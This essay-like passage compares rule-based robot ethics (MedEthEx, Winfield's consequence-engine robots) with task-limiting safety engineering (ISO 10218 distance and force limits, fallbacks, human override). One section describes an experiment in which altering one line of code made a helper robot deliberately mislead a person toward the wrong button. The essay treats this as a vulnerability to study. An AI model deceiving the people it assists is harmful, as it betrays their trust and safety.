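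As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose the harm from missing a dose rises evenly to a maximum of 4 units after eight hours. If the principle favours a reminder once the harm reaches 1 and an email to the doctor once it reaches 2, the robot reminds the patient after two hours and emails the doctor after four. For a vitamin pill, where missing a dose does at most 0.5 units of harm, the robot would accept the patient's refusal, judging by harm alone.

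This robot represents duties and chooses between them, which makes it an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme. But people had judged the training cases, the Andersons had chosen which duties counted, and a doctor had estimated what was at stake, so most of the moral decisions were made before the robot dealt with a patient. It had only a few options, such as reminding the patient, waiting or accepting the refusal, and the principle it followed is short enough that a careful designer might have written it without machine learning.

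Formosa and Ryan report the Andersons' claim that MedEthEx uncovered a principle of medical ethics that was implicit in expert judgements but that nobody had stated. The Andersons later built a program called GenEth to look for such principles in other fields. Even if the claim is right, it only supports using machines to study ethics. A hospital could write the resulting principle into its procedures without having a robot weigh ethical considerations.

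The Andersons think a machine shouldn't act on its own where ethicists disagree about the right answer. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they add that people should ultimately blame a machine's designers and builders for its unethical behaviour.

### A robot that simulates what happens next

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave its robot a simulator, which the group called a consequence engine, instead of a list of forbidden acts. The robot used the simulator to try out each possible action before choosing one. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains the idea with an example in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. The simulator scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

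| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the human's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot then protects itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is safest for the human. Here it turns right and risks a slow collision, because the human would fall into the hole if it did anything else. This rule amounts to Asimov's First Law ranked strictly above his Third, with a number in place of the word "harm".

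The group tested this with small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the simulations. Every half-second, the rescuer, A, simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 positions it could move to. A second robot, H, stood in for the human. It could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole.

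The first trial used A alone, with a goal placed so that the direct route led through the hole. A went around the hole every time. In the second trial, H headed straight for the hole. In every run, A left its route, drove at H until H swerved to avoid a collision, and then carried on to its goal.

For the third trial the group added another stand-in, H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs. A saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. A had enough time to save one, but it sometimes set off towards one robot, detected that the other was in danger too, turned towards that one, and reached neither in time. The successes were partly luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so A sometimes detected one danger first and was already on its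 way.

Robot A's trouble resembles Speedy's but has a different cause. Speedy's order conflicted with its self-protection, while A had two equally important rescues to choose between and recalculated from scratch twice a second without storing its last decision. Recalculating helped in the second trial by repeatedly correcting errors in A's forecast of where H would go, but it probably made the dithering worse in the third.

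Winfield's group could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2. They chose not to, partly to see how the robot would handle an evenly balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. Leaving the rule to ethicists is reasonable if it says whose life matters more. But a rule that the robot must finish the rescue it has started doesn't favour any particular person, and it would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 failures.

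Formosa and Ryan discuss an objection by Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, who argue that a more capable robot would have solved the problem and a more ethical one would not. Formosa and Ryan answer that in some situations no rescuer, however capable, could save everybody, so a robot needs a way to choose whom to save. Such situations do exist, but this experiment isn't a good example of one, since A managed to save both three times.

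### One changed line

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later reported a less welcome result in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). They used two Nao robots, one standing in for a human player and the other acting as its assistant. The player had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The assistant knew the correct button and had five options: do nothing, go to either button, or point at either one. About once a second, it predicted where the player was heading and what each option would lead to. It assumed that the player would believe it if it pointed.

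The assistant's program scored each predicted outcome with a formula, in which d is someone's final distance in metres from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away scores almost 1. The program calculated one score for the player and another for the assistant, then combined them in a single line of code, the only line the researchers changed.

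When the line used only the player's score, the assistant helped by pointing to the correct button unless the player was already heading for it. When the line used only the assistant's own score, the assistant went for the correct button itself and got in the player's way. When the line put a minus sign in front of the player's score, the assistant pointed to the wrong button if the player was about to choose the correct one, and otherwise did nothing.

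A small error can make any controller dangerous. For example, a misplaced minus sign in a lane-keeping program will steer the car off the road. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics, but they argue that ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" because a few rules control everything the robot does, so an attacker who finds those rules has little else to do.

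I think the reply is about half right, if we blame the prediction rather than the ethics. The hostile assistant could mislead the player because the helpful one already modelled where the player was going and what they would believe. A robot built to sell things might need the same kind of model, and it would be as easy to turn against its customers even if it had no ethical rules. A lift door has no such model, so the worst a hacker can make it do is close on someone. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to give a machine a detailed model of people unless its job requires one.

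Winfield's own opinion changed. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, a 2016 preprint by Vanderelst and Winfield, still called ethical robots a possible "pragmatic solution" for preventing harm to people in their care. By 2018 the two had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into driverless cars or any other robot whose failures could kill. They considered making the robot check its ethical rules against a secure server. In the preprint, a robot that failed the check would shut down. In the 2018 version it would keep running without its ethical rules, which makes sense only if the robot is acceptably safe without them, as defenders of bounded tasks would have designed it from the start.

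### What people had to supply

Few of these systems were ever built, and they are now part of the field's history. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to put moral principles into physical robots, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. Research of this kind continues on a small scale, and in December 2026 Robohub published an article about a University of Manchester tutorial on "Formal Ethical Agents and Robots". Newer attempts to write rules for robots often state them in ordinary language and use a language model to interpret them.

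Each of the four older systems worked in one narrow domain, and people gave it the morally relevant facts. Weld and Etzioni's planner had a full description of the disk and a list of what not to disturb. Arkin's governor received labelled targets, the Andersons' robot had the doctor's figures, and Winfield's had the position of the hole. So the rule-following robots that researchers built were also bounded by task, place and a short list of actions.

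The Andersons chose limited domains on purpose, because it is easier to agree about what a medicine robot should do than about ethics in general. Adam Poulsen similarly wants care robots to make moral decisions only within limited situations that people have set in advance. But because the experiments stayed within such limits, they don't show whether a robot could apply moral rules outside them, where the case for giving it moral rules is supposed to be strongest.

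These systems depended heavily on the facts supplied to them, as the case of the patient on the hospital floor shows. Weld and Etzioni's planner would find no violation, since the patient was already lying there when the order came. Winfield's robot scored danger by predicting falls and collisions. Someone lying still would get the same score whatever the robot did, so it would choose the action safest for itself and drive on. The Andersons' robot would bring the patient's pills at the usual time, and Arkin's governor would check the delivery robot's actions only if it proposed to fire a weapon. The designers could fix any of these systems by adding a rule about people lying on floors, but only if they anticipated the case.

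## Limiting the task instead of teaching the robot ethics

Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies how automation fails, made the fullest case for this side in 2009. Both were tired of Asimov, and Murphy's blog post about their article, CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people. The robot was avoiding sources of heat, including people's bodies.

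### What is wrong with each law

Murphy and Woods object most strongly to the First Law, because it makes the robot responsible for safety. Legally, a robot is a product. When one injures somebody, people look for whoever set it up incorrectly or failed to stop it in time, and the owner or manufacturer is liable. Murphy and Woods find it hard to imagine this changing unless robots get a legal status like that of corporations.

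Being accountable also means having to explain one's decisions, as well as paying damages. People make decisions knowing that someone may ask for an explanation and that a poor one will have consequences for them. Murphy and Woods argue that a robot would have to take part in this exchange to be considered a moral agent, and that improving the robot alone would not be enough. They add that manufacturers still often blame accidents on human error, even when the machine was running by itself. If a robot were officially in charge of safety, manufacturers could blame the robot too.

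They also called the First Law an anachronism because armies were already arming robots, which is even more true now. They called it moot because robots couldn't infallibly recognise people or work out what they intended. Robots recognise people much better than they did in 2009, though still not infallibly, but this improvement doesn't affect the objection about responsibility.

Murphy and Woods objected to the Second Law on the grounds that computers couldn't follow an open-ended conversation. Language models have made that objection largely outdated. But people also give orders by gesture and posture, and experienced teams use private codes that an outsider would miss. Murphy and Woods do think the law comes close to a better idea, that robots should take notice of the people around them. They ask whether a robot in a hospital corridor need only avoid hitting people or should also acknowledge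 them, as a polite person would.

Asimov's Third Law, which requires robots to protect themselves, puzzled Murphy and Woods because designers should want expensive robots to do this, yet many couldn't. A cheap Roomba vacuum cleaner can detect a staircase and avoid falling down it. The makers of bomb-disposal robots left all such decisions to a remote operator, which Murphy and Woods compare to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck. The operator may be tired and sees everything late through a poor interface.

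A remedy called *guarded motion* had existed since the 1960s. A person drives the robot, but onboard software blocks any move that would hit an obstacle, break a speed limit or cross a boundary, unless the driver explicitly insists. Murphy and Woods suspect that few robots had it because it needs extra sensors, and customers who don't expect trouble won't pay for them.

### Three replacement laws

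Murphy and Woods's first replacement law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". They thought their own field had a poor record on this. In 1995, a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to drive a car autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without getting all the permissions it needed, and was stopped in Kansas. Murphy and Woods write that some research groups had come to prefer asking forgiveness afterwards.

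Murphy and Woods list several precautions that a responsible team would take. A robot should return home if it loses its radio signal and stop moving if it loses GPS. It should carry a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, so that investigators can reconstruct what it was doing when something went wrong. The team should have a written safety plan and checklists for emergencies. Designers can do all this without predicting a particular failure, as long as they accept that signals sometimes drop out, which every engineer knows. Murphy and Woods complain that these features still weren't standard on robots.

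The second replacement is "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." If a hospital visitor told a delivery robot to open its drug drawer, the robot might ask for a superior to confirm the request. It could ignore a hacker.

The third lets a robot protect itself, provided it can smoothly hand over control to someone else. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods says a robot should normally refuse to drive off a ledge, but a person may occasionally need it to, and then it has to give that person control. The handover can also go the other way. Some aircraft don't let the pilot override certain automatic commands, because a human would sometimes react too slowly. Murphy and Woods want designers to identify these situations in advance and decide who should have control in each.

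IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that the replacement laws, like Asimov's, assume a robot that can make moral decisions. This is wrong about the first replacement law, which places no requirement on the robot. The objection has some force against the other two, since both begin "a robot must" and somebody has to decide which response is "appropriate". If the hospital writes a table of who may open which drawer, people have made that decision and the robot only looks up the answer. But a robot that has to judge whether an anxious relative deserves an exception is making a moral decision. Murphy and Woods do not rule this out, and they note the irony that their laws call for more capable robots, because responding well to people is harder than ignoring them.

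Part of the trouble comes from the three-law format. In the blog post, Murphy says that she insisted on three laws mirroring Asimov's to make a point, and agrees with Woods that anyone who wanted actual laws would do better to start again. Safety engineers had started elsewhere, and have a procedure for limiting what a machine can do that they use on presses and saws as well as robots.

### Intended use and hazards

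The robot's makers first state what it is for. For a hospital delivery robot, this might be "carries closed containers of up to 50 kilograms between named stations on three floors, among staff, patients and visitors". All their later safety work depends on this statement, so it no longer applies if the hospital starts using the robot to tow beds.

The makers must also consider how people will misuse the robot. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of a draft law on machinery, defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the instructions that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, somebody will hang a coat over the robot's scanner, and a child will eventually try to ride on it. The makers can't dismiss such misuse as the user's fault if they could easily have predicted it.

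The next step is hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the machine could hurt someone, estimate how severe and how likely each injury would be, and decide which risks they need to reduce. They include cleaning and repair, when people reach into places that are normally out of bounds. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2011 edition listed topics that the analysis had to cover, but the 2025 edition instead requires makers to follow ISO 12100, the general method for all machinery.

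A risk assessment covers one robot doing one job in one place. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three ways of having a robot fasten collars to an aircraft fuselage. The first puts the robot behind fences, the second uses fixed sensors to keep it apart from workers, and the third gives a moving robot a safety zone that travels with it. Each version needs its own risk assessment, even though the job is the same. The risk also depends on the payload. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of the new standard, contrasts a hot metal bolt with a larger but harmless box of paper tissues. Its drafters avoid the term "collaborative robot" because a robot arm that is safe beside people in one application may not be safe in another.

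Once the engineers have listed the hazards, they deal with each in a fixed order. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to remove the hazard if they can, then protect people from whatever remains, and finally warn them about it. For the hospital robot, the engineers would first make its body lighter and round its corners, then add a scanner that stops it, and finally put up a sign or hold a training session. The simplest protections need no software. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* mentions mechanical stops on a robot arm's joints, which keep it out of part of the room even if its controller fails.

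In a hazard analysis for the case of the patient on the corridor floor, engineers will certainly list "robot runs over a person lying down", and may add a low sensor to prevent it. They won't list the patient's injury, because the robot didn't cause it. A robot that stops a metre away and waits all night therefore meets every safety requirement. If the makers want it to call a nurse, they have to make that part of its task. Hazard analysis, the ordinary method of machine safety, covers the part of Asimov's First Law that forbids a robot to injure people, but not the part that forbids it to let them come to harm through inaction.

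### How reliable a safety function has to be

A protection that depends on the control system, such as a scanner that triggers the brakes, is a *safety function*. It can fail, so engineers specify how reliable it must be. They use two scales, *performance levels* from a to e and *safety integrity levels* from 1 upwards.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires performance level d, or integrity level 2, for most industrial robots. It allows the lower performance level b, or integrity level 1, for robots with a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a top speed of 250 millimetres a second. The 2011 edition set one requirement for all robots, so the change should make small robots cheaper.

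Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A failure is dangerous if it would leave someone unprotected, whether or not anyone is there at the time. A million hours is 114 years for one robot, but a thousand robots running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours in a year. At the highest rate level d permits, they would have almost nine dangerous failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because the fault has no effect until a person is in the way.

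The engineers who write standards argue in committee about what numerical safety limit is acceptable, publish the limit, and revise it if too many people get hurt. A robot that strictly ranked Asimov's laws would have no use for such a limit.

### Conditions, edges and fallbacks

Safety functions only work under certain conditions. Brakes that stop a delivery robot within 15 centimetres on dry vinyl need more distance on a wet ramp, and a scanner may not register a glass door. The makers therefore state the conditions in which they have shown the robot works, which engineers call its *operational design domain*. The term comes from automated driving, where a domain might be mapped city streets in dry weather at speeds below 50 kilometres an hour. For the hospital robot, it might be level indoor corridors at least two metres wide, with the lights on and the floor dry.

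A robot's intended use is the job it is for, and its design domain is a set of conditions that someone can check. The two overlap, but a robot can leave its design domain while still doing its intended job, for instance if a pipe bursts on its usual route.

A limit works only if the robot or a person can tell when the robot has reached it. The robot can easily monitor its speed and its position on a map, but a wet floor is harder to detect. The makers can add a sensor for it, or ask the cleaners to park the robot before they mop. Asking the cleaners is cheaper, but it relies on them remembering, which is why instructions come last in the order of protections.

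The robot also has to react before it reaches the limit. Suppose it moves at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs another 15 centimetres to stop. It will travel 25 centimetres after the point where it should have detected a ramp, so the boundary on its map has to be at least that far from the real edge.

Then the makers choose a *safe fallback*, the state that the robot enters when it leaves its domain or something breaks. For a robot arm this is usually a stop. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, programmed an arm to steer around people while it worked. When a late sensor reading or a sudden obstruction meant that the controller couldn't find a motion within all its limits, it stopped the task and braked as hard as the motors allowed. The 2025 standard also includes a restart interlock,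 which keeps a stopped machine from restarting unexpectedly.

Stopping isn't always the right fallback. A drone that loses its signal can't hover for long, so returning home makes more sense. A delivery robot that stops in front of a fire door creates a new hazard, so its makers might program it to move to the wall first. Makers have to analyse the fallback as carefully as the job, because a bad one can injure people. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car injured a pedestrian trapped underneath it by pulling over. Handing over to a person can also be a fallback, but only if someone is available and has time to understand the situation. Murphy and Woods call a bad handover "bumpy" and cite decades of research on how such handovers go wrong.

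### How close a robot may come

The best worked-out limit in robotics is a distance. When a robot shares a space with people and there is no fence, engineers calculate how much room it needs in order to stop before anyone reaches it. ISO published the formula in 2016 as part of a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, the 2025 standard took in that document and put the formula in a binding annex. In simplified form it is

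S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z

v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and S_s is the robot's stopping distance. C is how far somebody can reach into the monitored area before a sensor detects them, and Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

A person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot that is approaching them at 1.0 metre a second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3.

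| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot travel while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot stopping distance | measured | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | from the sensor | 0.20 |
| Position uncertainties | from the sensor and robot | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.19 |

So the robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.19 metres away. These numbers are illustrative, and an engineer would measure the real ones on the equipment.

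More than half of the distance comes from the person, who keeps walking until the robot stops. An engineer who counted the person's movement only during the reaction time would get 0.16 metres instead of 0.64, and the total would be almost half a metre too short. A slow reaction also adds a lot of distance because the person keeps walking. If it took 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, the total would rise by 26 centimetres.

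Slowing down helps a lot. At half the speed, with the same braking, the robot would need only 0.79 metres. Many factories apply this by dividing the floor around the robot into three zones, as *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes. The robot runs at full speed while people are in the green zone, slows down when somebody enters the yellow zone, and stops if anyone enters the red zone.

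Published figures need checking, though. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates the distance for the UR10e, a common robot arm, as 0.236 metres before adding the allowances for intrusion and uncertainty about the person's position. The calculation uses a top speed of 5 metres a second, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres, but an arm slowing evenly from that speed would travel 25 centimetres in that time. The reaction time of 4 milliseconds is two cycles of the arm's controller, so it leaves out the time a camera or scanner takes to detect somebody.

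That detection time can be the hard part. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) used cameras and neural networks to find people near a robot arm. To measure the delay, they had the robot's controller flash a light bulb and timed how long it took for the camera system to register the flash and the robot to slow down. The delays were longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system first had to process an image that didn't show the flash. The formula should use these longest delays, since a person may also step forward just after a picture is taken.

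The walking speed is an assumption too. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives 1.6 metres a second as the standard figure. Bricher and Müller use it when the person is more than half a metre away, and 2.0 metres a second at closer range. If someone ran at the robot at 3 metres a second, the two would need 1.75 metres between them, and a robot with its limit set at 1.19 metres would still be moving when the person reached it. By settling on a walking pace, the committee was deciding whom to protect and how well. That decision is easier to defend in a factory with trained staff than in a hospital where children visit.

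### The price of keeping a distance

A cautious limit can make a robot nearly useless. Parma and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the highest speed allowed at each distance. With their settings, a robot approaching a walking person could move at 1 metre per second when it was 1.48 metres away and at about 0.56 metres per second when it was 1 metre away, and it had to be stationary at 0.49 metres.

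A simulated arm picked up objects and put them down for 15,000 seconds, just over four hours, near a person whose movements had been recorded beforehand. With the conventional speed limit, the arm averaged 15% of its normal speed and finished 41 rounds. A second controller predicted how close the person would come, taking into account whether they were speeding up or slowing down, and could steer the arm around them. With this controller, the arm finished 994 rounds.

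The comparison makes the second controller look somewhat better than it is, because the conventional one had to stay on its path and could only slow down or wait. The second controller also let the arm stray far from its path, which in a real factory might mean hitting a shelf. A third controller, which could leave the path only within a set margin, cut the average deviation by 63%.

These controllers show that a robot can be very sophisticated within limits that researchers set, although people often picture a bounded robot as a stupid one. All of them worked to keep the person at least a fixed distance away, and the researchers chose that distance. The more advanced ones predicted human movement and planned around it, but they could not change the minimum distance.

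Some jobs require contact, so engineers limit the robot's force instead of its distance from people. Hartmann and colleagues describe a table in the 2025 standard that lists pressure and force limits for 29 regions of the body. It has separate values for clamping, when the person can't pull away, and for a knock, when the body part can recoil. The limits are based on measurements of pain thresholds. Asimov's robots had to work out what harm meant, whereas the table defines it in terms of force and pressure. That definition covers only what a moving machine does to a body, so it excludes harms such as frightening someone or reading their medical notes aloud.

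### What an inspector can check

The great practical advantage of limits like these is that someone other than the maker can test them. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a procedure from a European project, has the tester trigger a stop and measure the remaining gap. The robot passes if the gap is at least as large as the risk assessment requires. In the example above, a stationary dummy should end up at least 0.94 metres from the robot, which is 1.19 metres minus the 0.25 that the robot covers before it stops. That gap includes the 0.64 metres that a person would have walked. Anyone with the right measuring equipment can repeat the test and get roughly the same result.

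A tester could put a robot through a thousand situations to see how it behaves under the rule "do not allow a human to come to harm". The results would be useful, but there would be no particular number to compare them with.

A written limit also leaves a record. Under the 2025 standard, the company that installs a robot must document each safety function, including its reliability rating, inputs and outputs, response time and settings. The software produces a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the settings. After an accident, an investigator can use these records to find out whether the company chose a bad limit or somebody later changed a good one. Because the records lead to a named company, they provide the accountability that Murphy and Woods wanted. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, publishes a manual chapter to prepare its inspectors for visits to sites with robots.

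Hartmann and colleagues expect the requirements to raise engineering costs even for simple installations, because companies will have to buy instruments to measure contact forces and write much longer manuals. They think this may slow the spread of robots that work beside people, though the leading manufacturers had already adopted many of the requirements before publication.

A test of this kind can show that the robot meets its limit, but not that the limit was right. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* warns that the procedure validates one protection against one hazardous situation, and that users must finish their risk assessment first. If the assessment missed a hazard, the robot can pass every test and still be dangerous.

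### Hazards and people the makers missed

The method therefore depends on people being able to list the hazards in advance. ISO acknowledges that it can't list them all for every robot application because the applications vary too much. This isn't a major problem in itself, since each installer makes a separate list for each site. In a factory cell with one arm, one product and a few trained workers, a careful team can probably list nearly all the hazards.

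The list of hazards becomes harder to complete as the job becomes more open-ended. Habli, Lawton and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" in autonomous systems, which arises when the normal conditions for fully specifying what the system should do are missing. An engineer can't analyse the hazards of a job that nobody can fully describe, such as "help around the house" or, perhaps, "look after the patient".

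Engineers have developed these limits furthest in the places where limits are easiest to set. ISO's 2025 standard covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people allowed near the robot are working adults. It excludes medical and household robots, service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards of moving around on a mobile base. The hospital delivery robot falls outside the standard for several reasons. Other standards may apply, and ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016) suggests that the same principles can be useful beyond industry.

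The method also relies on a sensor that detects people, because the distance formula is no help if the system never registers that somebody is there. Factories have mostly dealt with this by using sensors that detect objects without classifying them. Bricher and Müller point out that a laser scanner can't distinguish a person from any other moving object, so the robot slows down for a trolley as it would for a worker. This wastes time but errs on the side of safety. This approach is also more honest than the heat-avoiding robot that Murphy complained about, as long as the makers describe their robot as a machine that stops for obstacles and don't claim that it protects human life.

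A robot that recognises people can work faster because it can ignore a trolley, but it can also mistake a worker for a trolley, which is a dangerous error. Makers would need to show how rarely this happens, to the same standard as for any other safety function, and that is difficult with a neural network. Parma and colleagues note, however, that companies have begun to sell sensors with certified real-time tracking of people, following a 2022 technical specification. More ambitious systems are still in the laboratory. Bricher and Müller used cameras to distinguish parts of the body, so that the robot could move faster near an arm than near a face, and it finished its work up to 15% sooner than with conventional safety equipment. They describe the system as a feasibility study and say that it is not certified or ready for use.

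## Whether robots need moral reasoning of their own

Machine ethicists, who try to build moral reasoning into machines, think robots will need some of their own in open settings, where tasks are hard to limit. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins collected the reasons these researchers had published, rejected them all, and called on the field to offer better ones. Formosa and Ryan then defended the reasons one at a time. Poulsen and seven colleagues, including the Andersons and Winfield, also replied, but they answered separately and sometimes sided with the critics.

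Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say there are six reasons for giving robots moral reasoning, though they discuss seven. They suspect that the reasons sound convincing mainly because each relies on the others for support. Together, the reasons form the argument that robots will inevitably work among people and could hurt them, so robots must have morals.

### Moral situations and moral roles

The argument from inevitability is that robots will have to make some moral decisions because they are entering hospitals, care homes and armies, where such decisions come up every day. The roboticist Scheutz goes further in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, arguing that any ordinary situation can become morally charged. A cat sitting on a robot vacuum cleaner might sprain an ankle jumping off when the machine starts. A warehouse robot might stop suddenly because a worker has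 come close, and the worker, who was about to dash past, might run into it. Both robots have safety precautions, and in the warehouse the precaution causes the injury. Scheutz thinks designers can't foresee every such case. Since he considers a ban on autonomous robots unrealistic, he concludes that the only way to minimise harm is to build robots that recognise and resolve moral situations much as people do.

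These two examples don't support Scheutz's argument very well. A vacuum cleaner with moral principles would still hurt the cat if it couldn't detect it, and a weight sensor in the lid would solve the problem without any principles. Scheutz has a better example, in which a care robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving its owner any medicine. The owner is in severe pain and asks for a painkiller that the robot knows to be harmless, but the network is down, so obeying the rule would make the owner suffer needlessly.

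Scheutz also explains why adding a few rules won't fix a robot's decisions. Its makers could give it a list of forbidden actions, but then it may do nothing, which can also be wrong. If they forbid doing nothing, the robot may find that all its options are forbidden. They could let it choose whichever forbidden action scores best on its usual measure, but that may ignore how badly people get hurt. If they add moral penalties to the measure, they have to weigh these against practical ones such as energy use. A robot that finds a badly wounded person might then wait for help because carrying the person to hospital would use too much energy. Ranking moral penalties strictly above practical ones would prevent this, but it would bring back the problem with Asimov's First Law, under which the slightest difference in harm outweighs every other consideration.

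Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that Scheutz's standard covers far too many machines. Industrial robot arms can kill people, and if "harm" includes leaking personal data, then phones and fridges can do harm too, yet nobody thinks a fridge needs moral reasoning. Like the therapy dog, a robot can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Their other example is Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate whether a heart attack is likely. Lives depend on the decision, but the human operator makes it. People could leave decisions to humans in other settings too, so they don't have to give machines moral roles.

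The philosopher Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, answers that Corti is the wrong example because it only assists a person. If an emergency service automated the whole job, including the decision to send an ambulance, the machine would take over the moral part too, even if no one meant to delegate it. The service could refuse to automate the job, but Fossa thinks it naive to expect people to make that choice on purely moral grounds.

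Fossa makes a good point, but it doesn't make moral machines inevitable. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, note that people decide whether to release such machines and can pass laws that keep a human in control. Winfield agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents aren't inevitable, and Formosa and Ryan concede that inevitability wouldn't be a reason in favour of them. Still, anyone who fully automates a job that calls for moral judgement has to decide where that judgement will come from, which could be rules that people write beforehand.

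### Is ethics more than safety?

Another argument for moral robots is that robots can hurt people, and moral reasoning would make them less likely to do so. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be made safer without moral reasoning, as a lawn mower is by the guard over its blades. They add that wanting moral robots just to prevent injuries reduces ethics to safety, leaving out rights, freedom and what makes a life good. They also think the word "moral" misleads customers into believing that a robot cares about them. They quote Noel Sharkey, who called the word a linguistic "trojan horse" because it brings in human concepts that are no part of the computer system.

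Formosa and Ryan agree that ethics is more than safety, and they use this against the proposal to build only safe machines. They list three kinds of case in which a safe robot isn't enough:

- Somebody will come to harm if the robot does nothing.
- The robot can protect one person or another, but not both.
- Safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine.

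Fossa describes another case of the third kind. A patient who is very weak but thinking clearly decides to stop eating, and her robot carer keeps feeding her without physically injuring her. Many people would say the robot is wronging her, even though it is safe.

Formosa and Ryan add the condition that handing the decision to a person must be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. This excludes the patient on the hospital floor, who will come to harm if the robot does nothing, because a nurse is a minute away. It also excludes Fossa's patient, who can wait while the robot stops feeding her and calls someone. The three kinds of case would otherwise cover a large part of hospital work, but the condition limits them mostly to emergencies and places with no staff.

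Sison and Redín answer each kind. If people might fall in a river, the authorities can put up a barrier or deploy a robot that does nothing but rescue people. The other two kinds arise only if people choose to let robots make such decisions. A barrier won't prevent every accident. The rescue robot is a better answer because it shows that a bounded task can include helping people. Its makers would do the moral reasoning when they decided that somebody should pull swimmers out, and the robot would need to recognise a person in trouble and swim well.

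Winfield almost makes the same point while arguing for the other side. He imagines a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole. He says the intention behind this act makes it moral, and more than a safety measure. He accepts that robots have no intentions, but says their designers do and that the robot carries those out. If so, a rescue robot with no ethical principles in its program would carry out its designers' good intentions just as well.

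Van Wynsberghe and Robbins defeat the version of the argument from harm that they address, but Formosa and Ryan replace it with a stronger one. Formosa and Ryan's cases show that designers have to think about more than injuries. To show that the robot should do some of that thinking itself, they need a case where nobody could have settled the question in advance and nobody can be reached in time.

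### Complex robots and open places

The argument from complexity is supposed to provide such cases. It is the same as Allen and colleagues' argument from the limits of foresight, that engineers can't program the right response to a situation they can't predict.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people can restrict where a robot works. They give the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its designers couldn't predict its next move, but this wasn't a moral problem because all it could do was play Go.

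Formosa and Ryan doubt that this works for anything that moves among people, because the only way to keep a driverless car out of places where it could hurt someone is not to use it. Robbins had proposed "envelopment" in a later paper, which means building a controlled space around a machine, like the inside of a dishwasher. For driverless cars this would mean special zones with machine-readable signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people outside the zones would be left with human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and that inside a zone a car could still break down or an animal could get in.

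AlphaGo is an extreme case, since none of its possible moves can injure anyone. Most limits on robots only reduce the harm they can do. If a delivery robot is light and moves at walking pace, its makers don't need to predict its route through a crowded lobby, because even its worst choice will probably do no more than bruise someone. They need to know the worst it can do, which is often much easier to establish than what it will do. But such limits only address harm that the robot causes. A low speed limit doesn't help a patient in need whom the robot drives past, so the AlphaGo reply applies to injuries in open settings but not to neglect.

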